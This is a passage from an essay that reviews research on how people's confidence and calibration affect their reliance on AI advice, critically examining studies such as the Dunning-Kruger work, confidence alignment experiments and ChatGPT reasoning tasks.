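The study also found that, across all 94 participants, a person's expected calibration error (ECE) correlated with their under-reliance (0.404) and over-reliance (0.343). Participants whose confidence was further from their accuracy tended to make more mistakes of both kinds, as the mechanism predicts.

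But low ability could produce part of both correlations, because these reliance measures count every wrong final answer, even if the person made the same mistake before seeing the advice. For example, two participants could ignore the AI and always report 80% confidence, with one right 80% of the time and the other 60%.

| | ECE | "Over-reliance" | "Under-reliance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 0 | 20% | 20% |
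| Right 60% of the time | 0.20 | 40% | 40% |

The less accurate participant has a worse score in every column, although neither participant ever used the advice. The table is based on the assumption that their errors are equally common whether the AI is right or wrong. Chance adds to the problem because all three scores come from the same 20 cases, so a run of unlucky guesses can raise a participant's ECE and her count of final errors together. Over-reliance is also measured on only five cases per person, the ones where the AI was wrong.

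Ma and colleagues tried training people's confidence in two later studies because of the correlations. The correlations are compatible with that plan but give it little support. A stronger analysis would compare people of equal initial accuracy, or count only the cases where a person wrongly changed or kept her answer.

### Overestimating one's score

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) examines reliance on AI through the Dunning-Kruger effect. Justin Kruger and David Dunning proposed in 1999 that people who are bad at a task tend to overestimate their ability because they lack the skill to notice their mistakes. If so, the people who most need an AI's help would be the least likely to accept it.

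In the study, 249 participants recruited online answered logic questions. Each question had a short passage and four possible answers. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. They did six questions, then four more that served as a tutorial for half of the participants, then another six. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six.

After each set of six questions, participants estimated how many of the answers they gave after seeing the advice were correct. He and colleagues subtracted the actual number from the estimate and called the result self-assessment, so a positive result meant that a participant had overestimated their score. On the first set, 101 of the 249 participants did so.

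| First six questions | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switch rate | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Wrong answers corrected when the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Right answers kept when the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

Overestimators switched to the AI's advice much less often than the others and corrected far fewer of their mistakes. He et al. conclude that overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance.

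The last row doesn't fit that conclusion. People who think too highly of themselves should be especially good at holding on to right answers when the AI is wrong, but the overestimators were the worst at it. (Each participant saw only two wrong pieces of advice in a set, so these percentages are very noisy.)

I think the measure itself explains the pattern better. Self-assessment is the estimate minus the final score, so anything that lowers the final score makes a participant look more like an overestimator.

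Suppose two participants each start with two right answers out of six, and both believe they finish with four. The first accepts correct advice twice and does finish with four, so she counts as accurate. The second ignores the same advice and finishes with two, so her under-reliance makes her count as overestimating by two. Giving up a right answer to follow wrong advice also lowers the final score, which would account for the last row.

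Participants were also judging answers they had given with the AI's help, so their estimate doesn't measure self-confidence before advice. Using an AI can itself inflate people's sense of how well they did.

Half the participants also saw explanations, which highlighted the phrases that had weighed most in the AI's answer. He and colleagues found that the explanations had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy, including among overestimators, and only 28.3% of those who saw them rated them positively. The researchers suggest that the phrases were hard to use because readers still had to work out how they fitted together.

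### The dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect

He and colleagues also compared the 63 least accurate participants with the 63 most accurate. In the bottom group, 46 overestimated their score, compared with seven in the top group. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger pattern, but critics have argued for more than twenty years that such a pattern can arise even if unskilled people are no worse than others at judging their own ability.

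One part of their argument is regression to the mean. If many imaginary people were each given a random test rank from 0 to 100 and an unrelated random rating of their own rank, the bottom quarter would have an average rank of 12.5 but an average self-rating of 50. They would overestimate themselves by 37.5 points, and the top quarter, with an average rank of 87.5, would underestimate themselves by the same amount. Any imperfect link between self-rating and performance will produce a weaker version of this effect.

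The other part is the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above the middle. If self-ratings average 65 instead of 50, the bottom quarter are too high by 52.5 points and the top quarter too low by only 22.5. This closely resembles the lopsided pattern Kruger and Dunning reported. Krueger and Mueller made this case in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002), where they repeated the experiment and found no evidence that differences in people's ability to judge themselves explained the pattern.

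The random numbers give reason to doubt that unskilled people have less self-knowledge than skilled people. They don't imply that people judge themselves well, since nobody in that example has any self-knowledge.

Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested that more directly in 2020 by checking whether people with lower measured intelligence made larger errors in judging their own intelligence. They found that the errors were about the same size at every level. Hiller replied that they probably got this result because they had converted people's self-ratings into IQ points on a linear scale, although IQ scores follow a bell curve.

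In The Psychologist, Dunning answered the critics with evidence that doesn't involve ranking people in quarters. In one class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 failed, and few of them realised it. A fixed pass mark means students don't have to compare themselves with others. But if nearly every student expects to pass, nearly all who fail will be wrong about their result and nearly all who pass will be right, even if no student has more insight than another. To establish that the students who failed had less insight, one would need to show that they were worse at telling their good attempts from their bad ones than the students who passed.

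The reason weak performers overestimate themselves matters little for reliance on AI. Suppose everyone believes they are right 70% of the time, but the weakest quarter are right only 50% of the time. That quarter will keep too many of their own answers, whether they are unusually bad at judging their own accuracy or just share a general belief that is wrong for them.

The dispute affects which remedy to choose. If weak performers can judge individual answers as well as other people do but are wrong about their average performance, showing them their record might be enough. If they can't recognise a good answer when they see one, they may have to get better at the task first. Kruger and Dunning reported that training people in the task reduced their overestimation. Regression to the mean also makes it risky to pick out "overestimators" from a short test, because many of them will have had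 bad luck and will do better next time without help.

### What the tutorial did

That risk affects the best-known part of the study by He and colleagues. In the tutorial, participants saw the correct answer to each of the four middle questions. Those who had answered a question wrong also saw an explanation of why their choice was wrong and the other one right. The AI gave wrong advice on two of the four questions, so the tutorial also revealed the AI's mistakes.

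The analysis covered the 87 participants who took the tutorial and had misjudged their score on the first six questions. Their average misjudgment fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. How their answers changed depended on whether they had originally overestimated or underestimated their score.

| | Had overestimated (50 people) | Had underestimated (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
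| Accuracy when they initially disagreed with the AI | 27% → 41% | 68% → 44% |
| Wrong answers corrected when the AI was right | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Right answers kept when the AI was wrong | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |

On the face of it, the tutorial helped people who overestimated themselves and harmed those who underestimated themselves. The overestimators improved on every measure, though none of the gains passed the strict significance threshold He and colleagues had set. The underestimators got worse on every measure, and all of those losses passed the threshold.

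He and colleagues suggest that the underestimators came to feel superior to the AI because they learned they were better than they had believed and also saw the AI make mistakes. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), which tested an exercise in debugging an AI system, suggests that underestimating the AI can also add to under-reliance, and warns against training that gives people a bad first impression of the system.

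The underestimators' behaviour doesn't suggest that they felt superior, though. Their switch rate hardly changed (47% before the tutorial and 48% after). When the AI was wrong, they kept fewer of their right answers than before, whereas people who felt superior should have kept more. Participants' average trust in the AI didn't fall either.

Regression to the mean would produce the same table. If a person has a 57% chance of getting each question right, the average in this study, luck alone will make their scores on six questions vary by about 20 percentage points (one standard deviation). People who underestimated their first score had often been lucky, and people who overestimated theirs had often been unlucky. Their luck should even out on the second set, and the two groups did score close together, at 55% and 51%.

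Chance could also account for most of the improvement in self-assessment. Of the 124 people who took the tutorial, 37 had estimated their first score exactly, and He and colleagues left them out of the comparison. The other 87 misjudged their first score by an average of 1.67 questions. With all 124 included, the average was 1.67 × 87/124, or about 1.17. If people's misjudgment on one set didn't predict their misjudgment on the next, and the tutorial had no effect, the 87 would be expected to average about 1.17 on the second set. They averaged 1.14. Some people probably do misjudge themselves consistently, in which case the tutorial caused some of the improvement, but the before-and-after figures can't show how much.

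Another result has a similar flaw. Among overestimators, a larger fall in self-assessment went with a larger gain in accuracy (a correlation of −0.77), and He and colleagues say that better self-assessment accounted for 59.3% of the gain. But self-assessment here is the estimated score minus the actual score, so if a participant gives the same estimate both times and gets one more question right, her self-assessment automatically falls by one.

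The study did include 125 people who answered the four middle questions without feedback. He and colleagues compared everyone's second set of answers and found no significant effect of the tutorial on accuracy or reliance. They attribute this to the tutorial helping some participants and harming others, but a tutorial with no effect on anyone would give the same result. They have released their data, so someone could compare overestimators who took the tutorial with those who didn't, and underestimators likewise. Until then, the harm to underestimators is unconfirmed, though worth checking for in other training.

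### Who gains from AI

A better design measures people's self-knowledge on one set of cases and their use of AI on another. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) did this in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, with 732 participants and 160 photographs of faces. Participants gave the probability that each person was over 21, and a payment rule rewarded honest probabilities. Half of the people in the photographs were over 21, and none were aged 20 to 22.

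The researchers randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's estimate on half the photographs. They told them the AI was calibrated, and more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. They used the other half to measure each participant's ability (the share of right answers) and calibration (how close the participant's average confidence was to that share).

Without AI, 79.5% of people were overconfident, and confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average. Seeing the AI's estimate raised accuracy by 6.9 points, from 65.5%. The gain varied with both traits. If *a* is a participant's ability and *c* her calibration, each in standard deviations above the average, the fitted gain in percentage points is

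$$\text{gain} = 6.16 - 2.16\,a + 1.35\,c$$

| | Well calibrated (*c* = 1) | Poorly calibrated (*c* = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability (*a* = −1) | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
| High ability (*a* = 1) | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

People who weren't very good at the task, and knew it, gained the most from the AI. The calibration effect has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.4 points, so its size is uncertain. The effect remained when Caplin and colleagues controlled for scores on a reasoning test. Calibration made almost no difference to accuracy among people who never saw the AI, which suggests that calibration isn't just another measure of ability.

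They also split the photographs by whether the AI was right. Less confident participants did relatively worse when it was wrong, and more confident participants did relatively worse when it was right. This is fairly good evidence for the mechanism in both directions, since the measure of confidence came from other photographs and so couldn't be affected by a participant's luck on the assisted ones. But using the AI may have changed how confident participants were, because they judged the photographs in eight blocks, and three of the four blocks without AI came after they had begun seeing its estimates.

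The size of the benefit may depend on how accurate the AI is. Most participants were overconfident, so among equally accurate people, the better calibrated were largely the less confident. This AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and 68% of those who saw its estimates would have done better by copying them. Almost anything that made participants defer more would therefore have helped, including unwarranted self-doubt, which would do more harm with a weaker AI.

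In an experiment by Caplin and colleagues, the gap in accuracy between participants at the 75th and 25th percentiles was 5.84 points without AI and 3.86 with it. They estimate that it would fall to 2.30 if everyone were perfectly calibrated, because the less able participants also tended to be the worst calibrated. This assumes that improving people's calibration would help them as much as being well calibrated already seems to help others. The experiment randomly assigned AI assistance but couldn't do the same for calibration, and well-calibrated people may also be more careful in other ways.

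### Radiologists

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern in professionals, using data from an earlier experiment in which 227 radiologists gave probabilities for findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. A diagnosis counted as right if it agreed with the average judgment of five experts. Martin measured each radiologist's ability and calibration for a given patient using only the other patients, to keep chance from creating a false link.

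The radiologists were about 90.1% accurate without AI, and AI raised this by only 0.52 percentage points. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 0.49 points. That is nearly as large as AI's average benefit, but it amounts to one more correct judgment in about 200.

Calibration was not associated with the gain when Martin left ability out of the analysis. This can happen if more accurate radiologists are also better calibrated. They have less to gain because they are already accurate, but their calibration helps them gain more, so the two effects offset each other.

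The result is fragile. The estimate kept its sign in all the checks with this measure of calibration, but it lost statistical significance in several, for example when every radiologist had equal weight (p = 0.054). It also wasn't significant when Martin measured calibration with a version of ECE (p = 0.24). Martin, one of the researchers behind the face experiment, had not registered the analysis in advance. I count the result as weak support, but strong support would be difficult to find in this setting because the AI changed accuracy so little.

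*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all. The overall rejection rate fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. The data don't show whether radiologists who rejected more flags were overconfident or better at spotting false alarms. Finding out would require measuring each radiologist's confidence and accuracy without the AI.

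### Knowing which cases to hand over

Someone can be right about her average accuracy and still not know which of her answers are wrong. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, tested whether people can tell which of their answers are likely to be wrong. Participants sorted 100 photographs, choosing from ten categories each time. Some could pass any photograph to an AI, whose answer then counted as theirs. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but never saw its answers, so they had to decide which photographs to pass on by judging whether they knew the answer themselves.

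| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could hand photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that handed photographs to people | 87.0% |

The option to delegate didn't significantly improve people's accuracy, and they would have done better by delegating every photograph to the AI. The AI delegated far more successfully with a simple rule. It gave people every photograph for which its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people alone. Only three of the 146 people paired with the AI brought the combined result below what the AI achieved alone.

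On the easier photographs, people delegated to the AI more often as difficulty rose. On the 41 photographs that fewer than 70% of people could sort correctly, delegation was unrelated to difficulty. In a second experiment with 453 people, Fügener and colleagues told one group to delegate whenever they were less than fully certain, and enforced this rule automatically for another group. Accuracy was 1.9 points higher with the advice than with no rule (not significant), and 2.7 points higher with enforcement. Participants followed the advice, so reluctance to use the AI can't explain the small gain. The researchers conclude that people lack metaknowledge, their term for knowing what one knows.

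But the participants had some idea of which of their answers to doubt. When people without a rule kept a photograph for themselves, their accuracy rose with their certainty rating, from 43% at the lowest of four levels to 52%, 68% and then 87% at the highest.

Part of the difficulty was the AI's accuracy on the photographs that participants doubted. Fügener and colleagues report that the person, the AI or both were right in 89.9% of cases. People alone were right in about 71.7%, so the AI must have been right in another 18.2%, which is 64% of the 28.3% that people got wrong. This is well below the 77% that participants had in mind. Even if someone had handed over only the photographs they would have got wrong, the AI would have got more than a third of them wrong too.

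The rule also called for delegating photographs at the third certainty level, where people without a rule were right 68% of the time. If the AI did no better than that on these photographs, delegating them did not improve accuracy. The small improvement could therefore come from people and the AI making errors on the same photographs, as well as from people misjudging themselves. To separate these causes, we would need the AI's accuracy at each level of the person's certainty. People would also need to know this to delegate well.

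## How the AI changes a person's confidence in themselves

The confidence gap is easiest to interpret when a person's self-confidence and the AI's confidence are independent, but hard cases tend to lower both. There is also evidence of a more direct link, in which working with an AI can make people more or less sure of their own answers even though those answers are no better or worse than before.

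In 2017, Dan Bang and colleagues found that people's average confidence levels were more similar when they made perceptual judgments in a group than when they made them alone, even if some members were more accurate than others. Psychologists call this confidence alignment. *As Confidence Aligns* tested whether people's confidence also aligns with that of an AI, which doesn't adjust to them in return.

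### Forty cases alone, forty with an AI, forty alone

In that experiment, 270 Americans guessed incomes from census profiles in three stages of 40 cases each. They worked alone in the first and third stages and with an AI in the second. For each case, they first gave their own answer and marked their confidence on a slider. In the second stage, they then saw the AI's answer and confidence. The AI was right on 32 of its 40 cases (80%) and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated overall. Participants were right 64% of the time on their own.

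The AI had one of three roles. As an adviser, it left the final decision to the participant. As a peer, it had equal status with the participant, and the more confident of the two decided each case. In the third role, the AI's answer was always final, and participants only watched. For each role, half the participants learned after every case whether the answers were right.

For each stage, the researchers averaged each participant's confidence and measured how far it was from 80.4%. This distance was 0.42 standard deviations smaller in the second stage than in the first, and still 0.30 standard deviations smaller in the third, when participants no longer had the AI. Among the 90 people the AI advised, the distance in the second stage averaged 7.9 points, with a standard deviation of 5.2. If distances varied about as much in the whole sample, people's confidence moved a little over two points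 closer to the AI's between the first and second stages, or roughly a fifth of the way.

The AI's role made no significant difference, so people who only watched it decide were affected too. Feedback reduced the effect. Without feedback, the distance shrank by 0.53 standard deviations in the second stage, and most of that change (0.41) remained in the third. With feedback, the distance shrank by only 0.32, and in the third stage it no longer differed significantly from the first. The researchers suggest that feedback moves people's confidence towards their own accuracy, which for most of them was well below 80%.

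Participants' accuracy didn't change from stage to stage, so they hadn't become surer by getting better at the task. But practice can make people surer without making them more accurate. Most participants started out less confident than the AI, so any general rise in confidence would have brought them closer to it. The researchers reply that some participants who had been more confident than the AI became less confident, which a general rise can't explain. This supports the AI's influence, though a few people would probably have lost some confidence over 120 cases anyway. No group worked alone throughout, and none worked with an AI whose average confidence was different, such as 60%. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people's confidence moved towards 80%, but weaker evidence that the AI's figures caused the change.

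### A shift in the average or copying case by case

In this experiment, people reported their own confidence for each profile before they saw the AI's figure, so they couldn't have copied it. Alignment here means that their average confidence moved toward the AI's, as if they had learned from earlier cases how sure they ought to sound.

A person's confidence can move towards the AI's average confidence or towards its confidence in each case, and the two affect her discrimination differently. Suppose a participant is 80% sure about a surgeon's income and 60% sure about a carpenter's, while the AI shows 55% for the surgeon and 95% for the carpenter. If she moves 30% of the way towards the AI's average of 75% on both, she ends up at 78.5% and 64.5%. Her calibration has changed, but she is still surer about the surgeon, so her discrimination is intact. If she instead moves 30% of the way towards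 the AI's figure for each case, she ends up at 72.5% and 70.5%, almost equally sure of both answers. Copying might even improve her discrimination if the AI is good at distinguishing easy cases from hard ones. But her confidence would then partly repeat the AI's, and she would learn less from comparing the two.

Participants give their confidence in the final answer after seeing the AI's confidence, so the AI's figure can influence theirs. In the adviser role, the average distance between the two fell from 7.9 points for initial answers to 3.0 for final ones. The distance was smaller when the final answer matched the AI's (3.3 points) than when it didn't (6.8). Much of this is sensible, because someone who takes the AI's answer has reason to adopt a similar level of confidence in it, and most final answers did match the AI's. In 69% of cases the participant agreed with the AI both before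 and after seeing its answer, and in another 19% the participant switched to the AI's answer.

### What alignment does to calibration

When a person's confidence moves towards the AI's, their calibration can get better or worse, depending on where they start. *As Confidence Aligns* groups people by whether their average confidence was above or below their own accuracy, and whether it was above or below the AI's confidence.

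| Participant in the second stage | People | Effect of moving towards the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, surer than the AI | 25 | Better calibration |
| Overconfident, less sure than the AI | 201 | Worse calibration |
| Underconfident, surer than the AI | 0 | Worse calibration |
| Underconfident, less sure than the AI | 44 | Better at first, worse if she overshoots |

Three-quarters of the participants were in the second group, as one would expect when people who are right 64% of the time work with an AI that is 80% confident. A less confident AI would have left more people in the first group, where alignment helps. The paper therefore suggests pairing overconfident people with a less confident AI.

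In the second group, people whose confidence was closer to the AI's had a higher expected calibration error (a correlation of −0.80 between distance and error, with accuracy held constant). This is nearly true by definition, because among overconfident people of equal accuracy, those who report more confidence have a larger gap between their confidence and their accuracy. The correlation is consistent with the reasoning in the table but adds little evidence for it.

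The researchers also looked at whether more accurate people were more confident. The correlation was 0.17 in the first stage, 0.06 in the second and 0.03 in the third. They read this decline as a sign that the AI disrupted the link. But the link was weak to begin with, and with 270 people each correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, so some of the decline could be chance.

The evidence that poorer calibration led to poorer decisions has a different weakness, which is that low ability alone could explain it, as with the correlations that Ma and colleagues found. In the adviser role, people with a larger calibration error under-relied on the AI more, over-relied on it less and had lower final accuracy. Someone who makes more mistakes has more chances to under-rely on the AI by keeping a wrong answer when it is right, and fewer chances to over-rely on it by giving up a right answer when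 it is wrong.

### How alignment narrows the gap

A simple model shows why this matters for decisions. Suppose a person moves a fraction *k* of the way from her own confidence *C* towards the AI's confidence *A*:

$$C' = C + k\,(A - C)$$

The gap that remains is

$$A - C' = (1-k)\,(A - C)$$

If *k* is 0.3, someone who was 60% sure when the AI was 90% sure becomes 69% sure. The confidence gap falls from 30 points to 21 without any new information about the case.

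If a person uses the gap to decide whether to switch to the AI's answer, alignment changes her decisions. In an invented example, she switches in half of all disagreements when the gap is 20 points, and her log-odds of switching rise by 0.04 with each further point. She would switch in 60% of disagreements at a gap of 30, but in only 51% if alignment narrowed the gap to 21. Switching less often lowers her accuracy somewhat if the AI is usually right in such disagreements, and raises it by accident if she is usually right.

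Alignment raises her confidence from 60% to 69% whether or not the AI agrees with her, because she responds to the AI's level of confidence and ignores which answer it gave. If she and the AI are both calibrated and their errors are independent, the chance that she is right falls from 60% to 14% when the AI has 90% confidence in the other answer, and rises to 93% when it has 90% confidence in hers.

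A shift in a person's average confidence can reverse the gap between her and the AI. Someone whose confidence rises from 60% to 66% after working with an AI that averages 80% is now more confident than the AI on a case where it shows 65%. Under the peer role's rule, the more confident party decides, so her answer would now be used instead of the AI's. Systems that calibrate the AI's score separately at each level of the person's confidence, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose, would also be affected. They would have to collect people's confidence again after people had worked with the AI for a while, since a report of 66% might now mean what 60% used to mean.

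### Planning with a chatbot

Chatbots usually give advice in fluent prose without a confidence percentage, so people have no figure to align their own confidence with. Their self-confidence can still change. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, participants planned events such as a staff retreat and a dinner party. They rated their confidence in planning each event from 1 to 7, both before and after planning it.

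In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see advice from GPT-4. Those who chose to see it became more confident in the AI, and those who declined became more confident in themselves. But people who ask for advice may differ from people who don't, so the second study randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Seeing the advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the income experiment.

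It is less clear what the participants had become confident about. After each plan, they rated how confident they had been in planning the event, and those who had just used a chatbot's list may well have counted the list in their rating. The ratings can't show whether they would also have felt surer about planning the next event alone. Advice-takers did write more detailed plans, which is a fair reason to feel somewhat surer. However, the researchers had removed one key step from the advice, and people who relied on it tended to leave that step out without noticing.

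### Reasoning with ChatGPT

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) asked people about their performance with and without AI. In the first study, 246 Americans solved 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, they got 13.0 right and thought they had got 16.5. A larger sample in an earlier study by other researchers averaged 9.5 without help.

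People also had trouble telling which of their answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 82% on right answers and 77% on wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 62%, where 50% is chance. Participants with more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. Of the 246 participants, 145 described relying heavily on the chatbot, for example by pasting in the question and taking its answer.

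The second study added a group without AI and promised extra pay for accurate estimates.

| | Actual score out of 20 | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The headline of Aalto University's announcement of the published paper, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is a causal claim that these averages don't support. People overestimated their scores by nearly four questions with or without ChatGPT. ChatGPT raised their scores by 3.6 questions and their estimates by 3.5, so on average they judged its benefit almost exactly.

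In one sense, the ChatGPT group still knew less about its mistakes. Its members got 6.7 questions wrong on average but thought they had got 2.9 wrong, or 43% of the true number. Members of the group without AI got 10.3 wrong and thought they had got 6.4 wrong, or 62%. When people make fewer errors, overestimating their score by the same amount means they miss a larger share of those errors, which matters when they decide how carefully to check their work.

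The first study also suggests that the overestimate came more from participants' view of ChatGPT than from their view of themselves. Both before and after the test, they estimated that they would get 11.6 questions right without AI, so solving the problems with ChatGPT had not raised their opinion of their own unaided reasoning. But their estimate of what ChatGPT would score alone rose from 16.5 to 17.7, when its actual average was 13.7. Someone who mostly accepts ChatGPT's answers and believes it gets nearly 18 right will expect a high score for herself.

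### Saying "I don't know"

A person's confidence also affects whether they answer at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

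In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The later experiments also varied whether money was at stake. When it was, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
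|---|---|---|
| Second, no stakes | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Second, stakes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Third, no stakes | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Third, stakes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Fourth, no stakes | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Fourth, stakes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

In the fourth experiment the advice appeared automatically, and the effect was about the same as when people had to ask for it. Putting money at stake made people consult the AI a little less and answer more accurately, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Guessing also lost them more money. Going by the second experiment's figures, people with stakes lost about 1 cent per question without AI and about 6 cents with it.

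The second experiment also asked for confidence from 0 to 100. Without stakes, it averaged 30 among people without AI and 76 among people who could consult it. Some of the first group had declined to answer, which lowers their average, but not by much. Even if they had all rated their confidence at zero, the people who did answer would have averaged only about 36. (People without AI declined less often in this experiment than in the others. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the confidence question encouraged guessing, which would be another case of a measurement changing what it measures.)

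Participants gave these ratings after seeing the advice and never gave an initial answer, so the ratings don't measure self-confidence in one. A participant who is 76 out of 100 confident that the uniform was red may just trust the chatbot that said so. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that having an answer available lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. But a 46-point rise in confidence would put many answers above the threshold even if it hadn't changed. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare how often people decline to answer at the same level of confidence, with and without AI.

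Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would tend to get wrong, and those who had found chatbots reliable elsewhere had some reason to trust this one. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces how often people decline to answer by as much. If it does, much of the change would be an improvement, since someone who has just received a probably correct answer no longer has to say that she doesn't know.

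### Does AI separate self-assessment from performance?

In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) brings several of these findings together and proposes that AI separates four things that usually go together: the quality of what people produce, how well they understand it, how able they think they are, and how well calibrated they are. On this account, AI improves people's work much more than their understanding of it, and because they judge themselves by the work, their calibration gets worse or fails to improve. Koch thinks the common claim that AI amplifies the Dunning-Kruger effect, which is itself disputed, is too simple.

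There is good evidence that results with AI can be a poor guide to what someone has learned. Koch cites a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 school students. Practising with a GPT-4 chatbot raised their scores by 48% during the sessions, but they did 17% worse than the control group once they no longer had the chatbot. The experiment doesn't show that the students misjudged how much they had learned.

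The best evidence for the second step is the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, in which participants' estimates of their scores rose almost exactly as much as the scores did. But these were estimates of scores achieved with ChatGPT, so participants were right to base them on the assisted work. The step would be a mistake only if people credited the AI's work to their own ability, but participants' estimates of their unaided scores didn't change.

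The third step is even weaker. Koch says the gap between people's self-assessment and their performance widens with AI, but when there was a proper control group, the gap was the same with and without AI. That result fits his milder claim that calibration doesn't improve. He also cites *As Confidence Aligns* as evidence that people who had worked with a highly confident AI stayed more confident afterwards. But every participant worked with the same AI, so the experiment can't show whether a highly confident AI affects people differently from a less confident one.

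*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. Its 704 participants predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, people without AI got 0.93 more questions right than they had predicted, and people with ordinary AI access got 0.53 more. The study found no significant difference across its five groups in these prediction errors, or in how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

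The overall test doesn't prove that AI has no effect, because it includes three other groups, which makes it less sensitive to a difference between these two. Compared on their own, the two groups differ by 0.40 questions with a standard error of about 0.19, which would just reach the usual level of significance without correction for multiple comparisons. If the difference is real, people with AI rated themselves higher relative to their scores. Since both groups underestimated themselves, the AI group's predictions were closer to their actual scores on average.

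Koch's distinction between the product and the ability is useful, even though his evidence doesn't show that people judge the two separately. The crucial test is to have people work with AI, ask them how well they would do without it, and then compare their predictions with how well they actually do without it.

### Less confidence beside a machine

The presence of an AI can also make people less sure of themselves. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell* (Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues, 2024), 14 people judged which of two patches of moving dots was drifting closer to vertical. They answered, reported whether they were sure, saw a partner's answer and could then change their own. In some blocks of trials they believed the partner was another person, and in others a machine-learning algorithm. The researchers had invented both partners and programmed them to be equally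 accurate.

Participants were sure of their answers less often when they thought their partner was a machine, although they were just as accurate. They also changed their answers more often. The analysis suggests that believing the partner was a machine affected confidence and switching separately, so the extra switching wasn't only a result of lower confidence. Since both partners were more accurate than the participants were likely to be, switching more often would usually have improved their answers.

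*Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* (Dolan, 2025) quotes Rémi Sanchez's guess that people assumed the machine was better at the task and lowered their confidence to rely on it more. They may instead only have become stricter about the word "sure". The scale had two options, so someone who was 75% confident might choose "I am sure" with a human partner and "I am not sure" with a computer. The sample is also small, though each person made 576 judgments, which helps in comparing how the same person behaved with each partner.

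Feeling outclassed by a machine widens the confidence gap, whereas confidence alignment with a confident AI narrows it and makes switching less likely. Both effects can occur, because the experiments showed people different information. In the income task, the AI displayed a confidence figure that averaged 80%, which gave people a level to move towards. Sanchez and colleagues displayed no confidence for either partner, so participants had only their beliefs about people and machines to go on. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving participants the same AI and randomly showing them a high confidence figure, a low one or none, while another group works alone throughout.

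## Showing people an estimate of their own likely correctness

People's confidence in their answers is often inaccurate, and working with an AI can change it. Instead of relying on this confidence, a system can use a person's past answers to estimate how likely they are to be right on the current case. Ma and colleagues (2023) call this probability the person's correctness likelihood. They developed a method for estimating it and tested three ways of using it alongside the AI's calibrated confidence.

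Asking people how confident they were would have been simpler, but a small preliminary study found no significant correlation between participants' confidence and their accuracy, though a small study can easily miss a moderate correlation. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* gives another reason to doubt self-reports. Higher confidence went with more complete plans among participants who declined the chatbot's advice, but with less complete plans among those who asked for it.

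### From 20 answers to an estimate

Ma and colleagues used the income task with five attributes: age, years of education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours. Participants first judged 20 profiles alone, without learning whether they were right.

The system then fits a decision tree to her answers. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is over 30, that ends in a prediction. In a pilot with 20 people, ten viewed a diagram of their own tree, and seven of those ten said it didn't represent how they had decided. Ma and colleagues therefore convert the tree into separate rules. One rule might predict "over $50,000" for anyone over 30 with more than 13 years of education.

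Next, the participant can add, delete or change rules. A button shows her how many of her 20 answers conflict with a given rule.

When a new profile arrives, the system finds the ten most similar profiles among the census records used to train the AI, for which it knows the actual incomes. It applies her rules to each of the ten and checks whether they give the right answer. The estimate is an average of the results that gives more weight to closer profiles:

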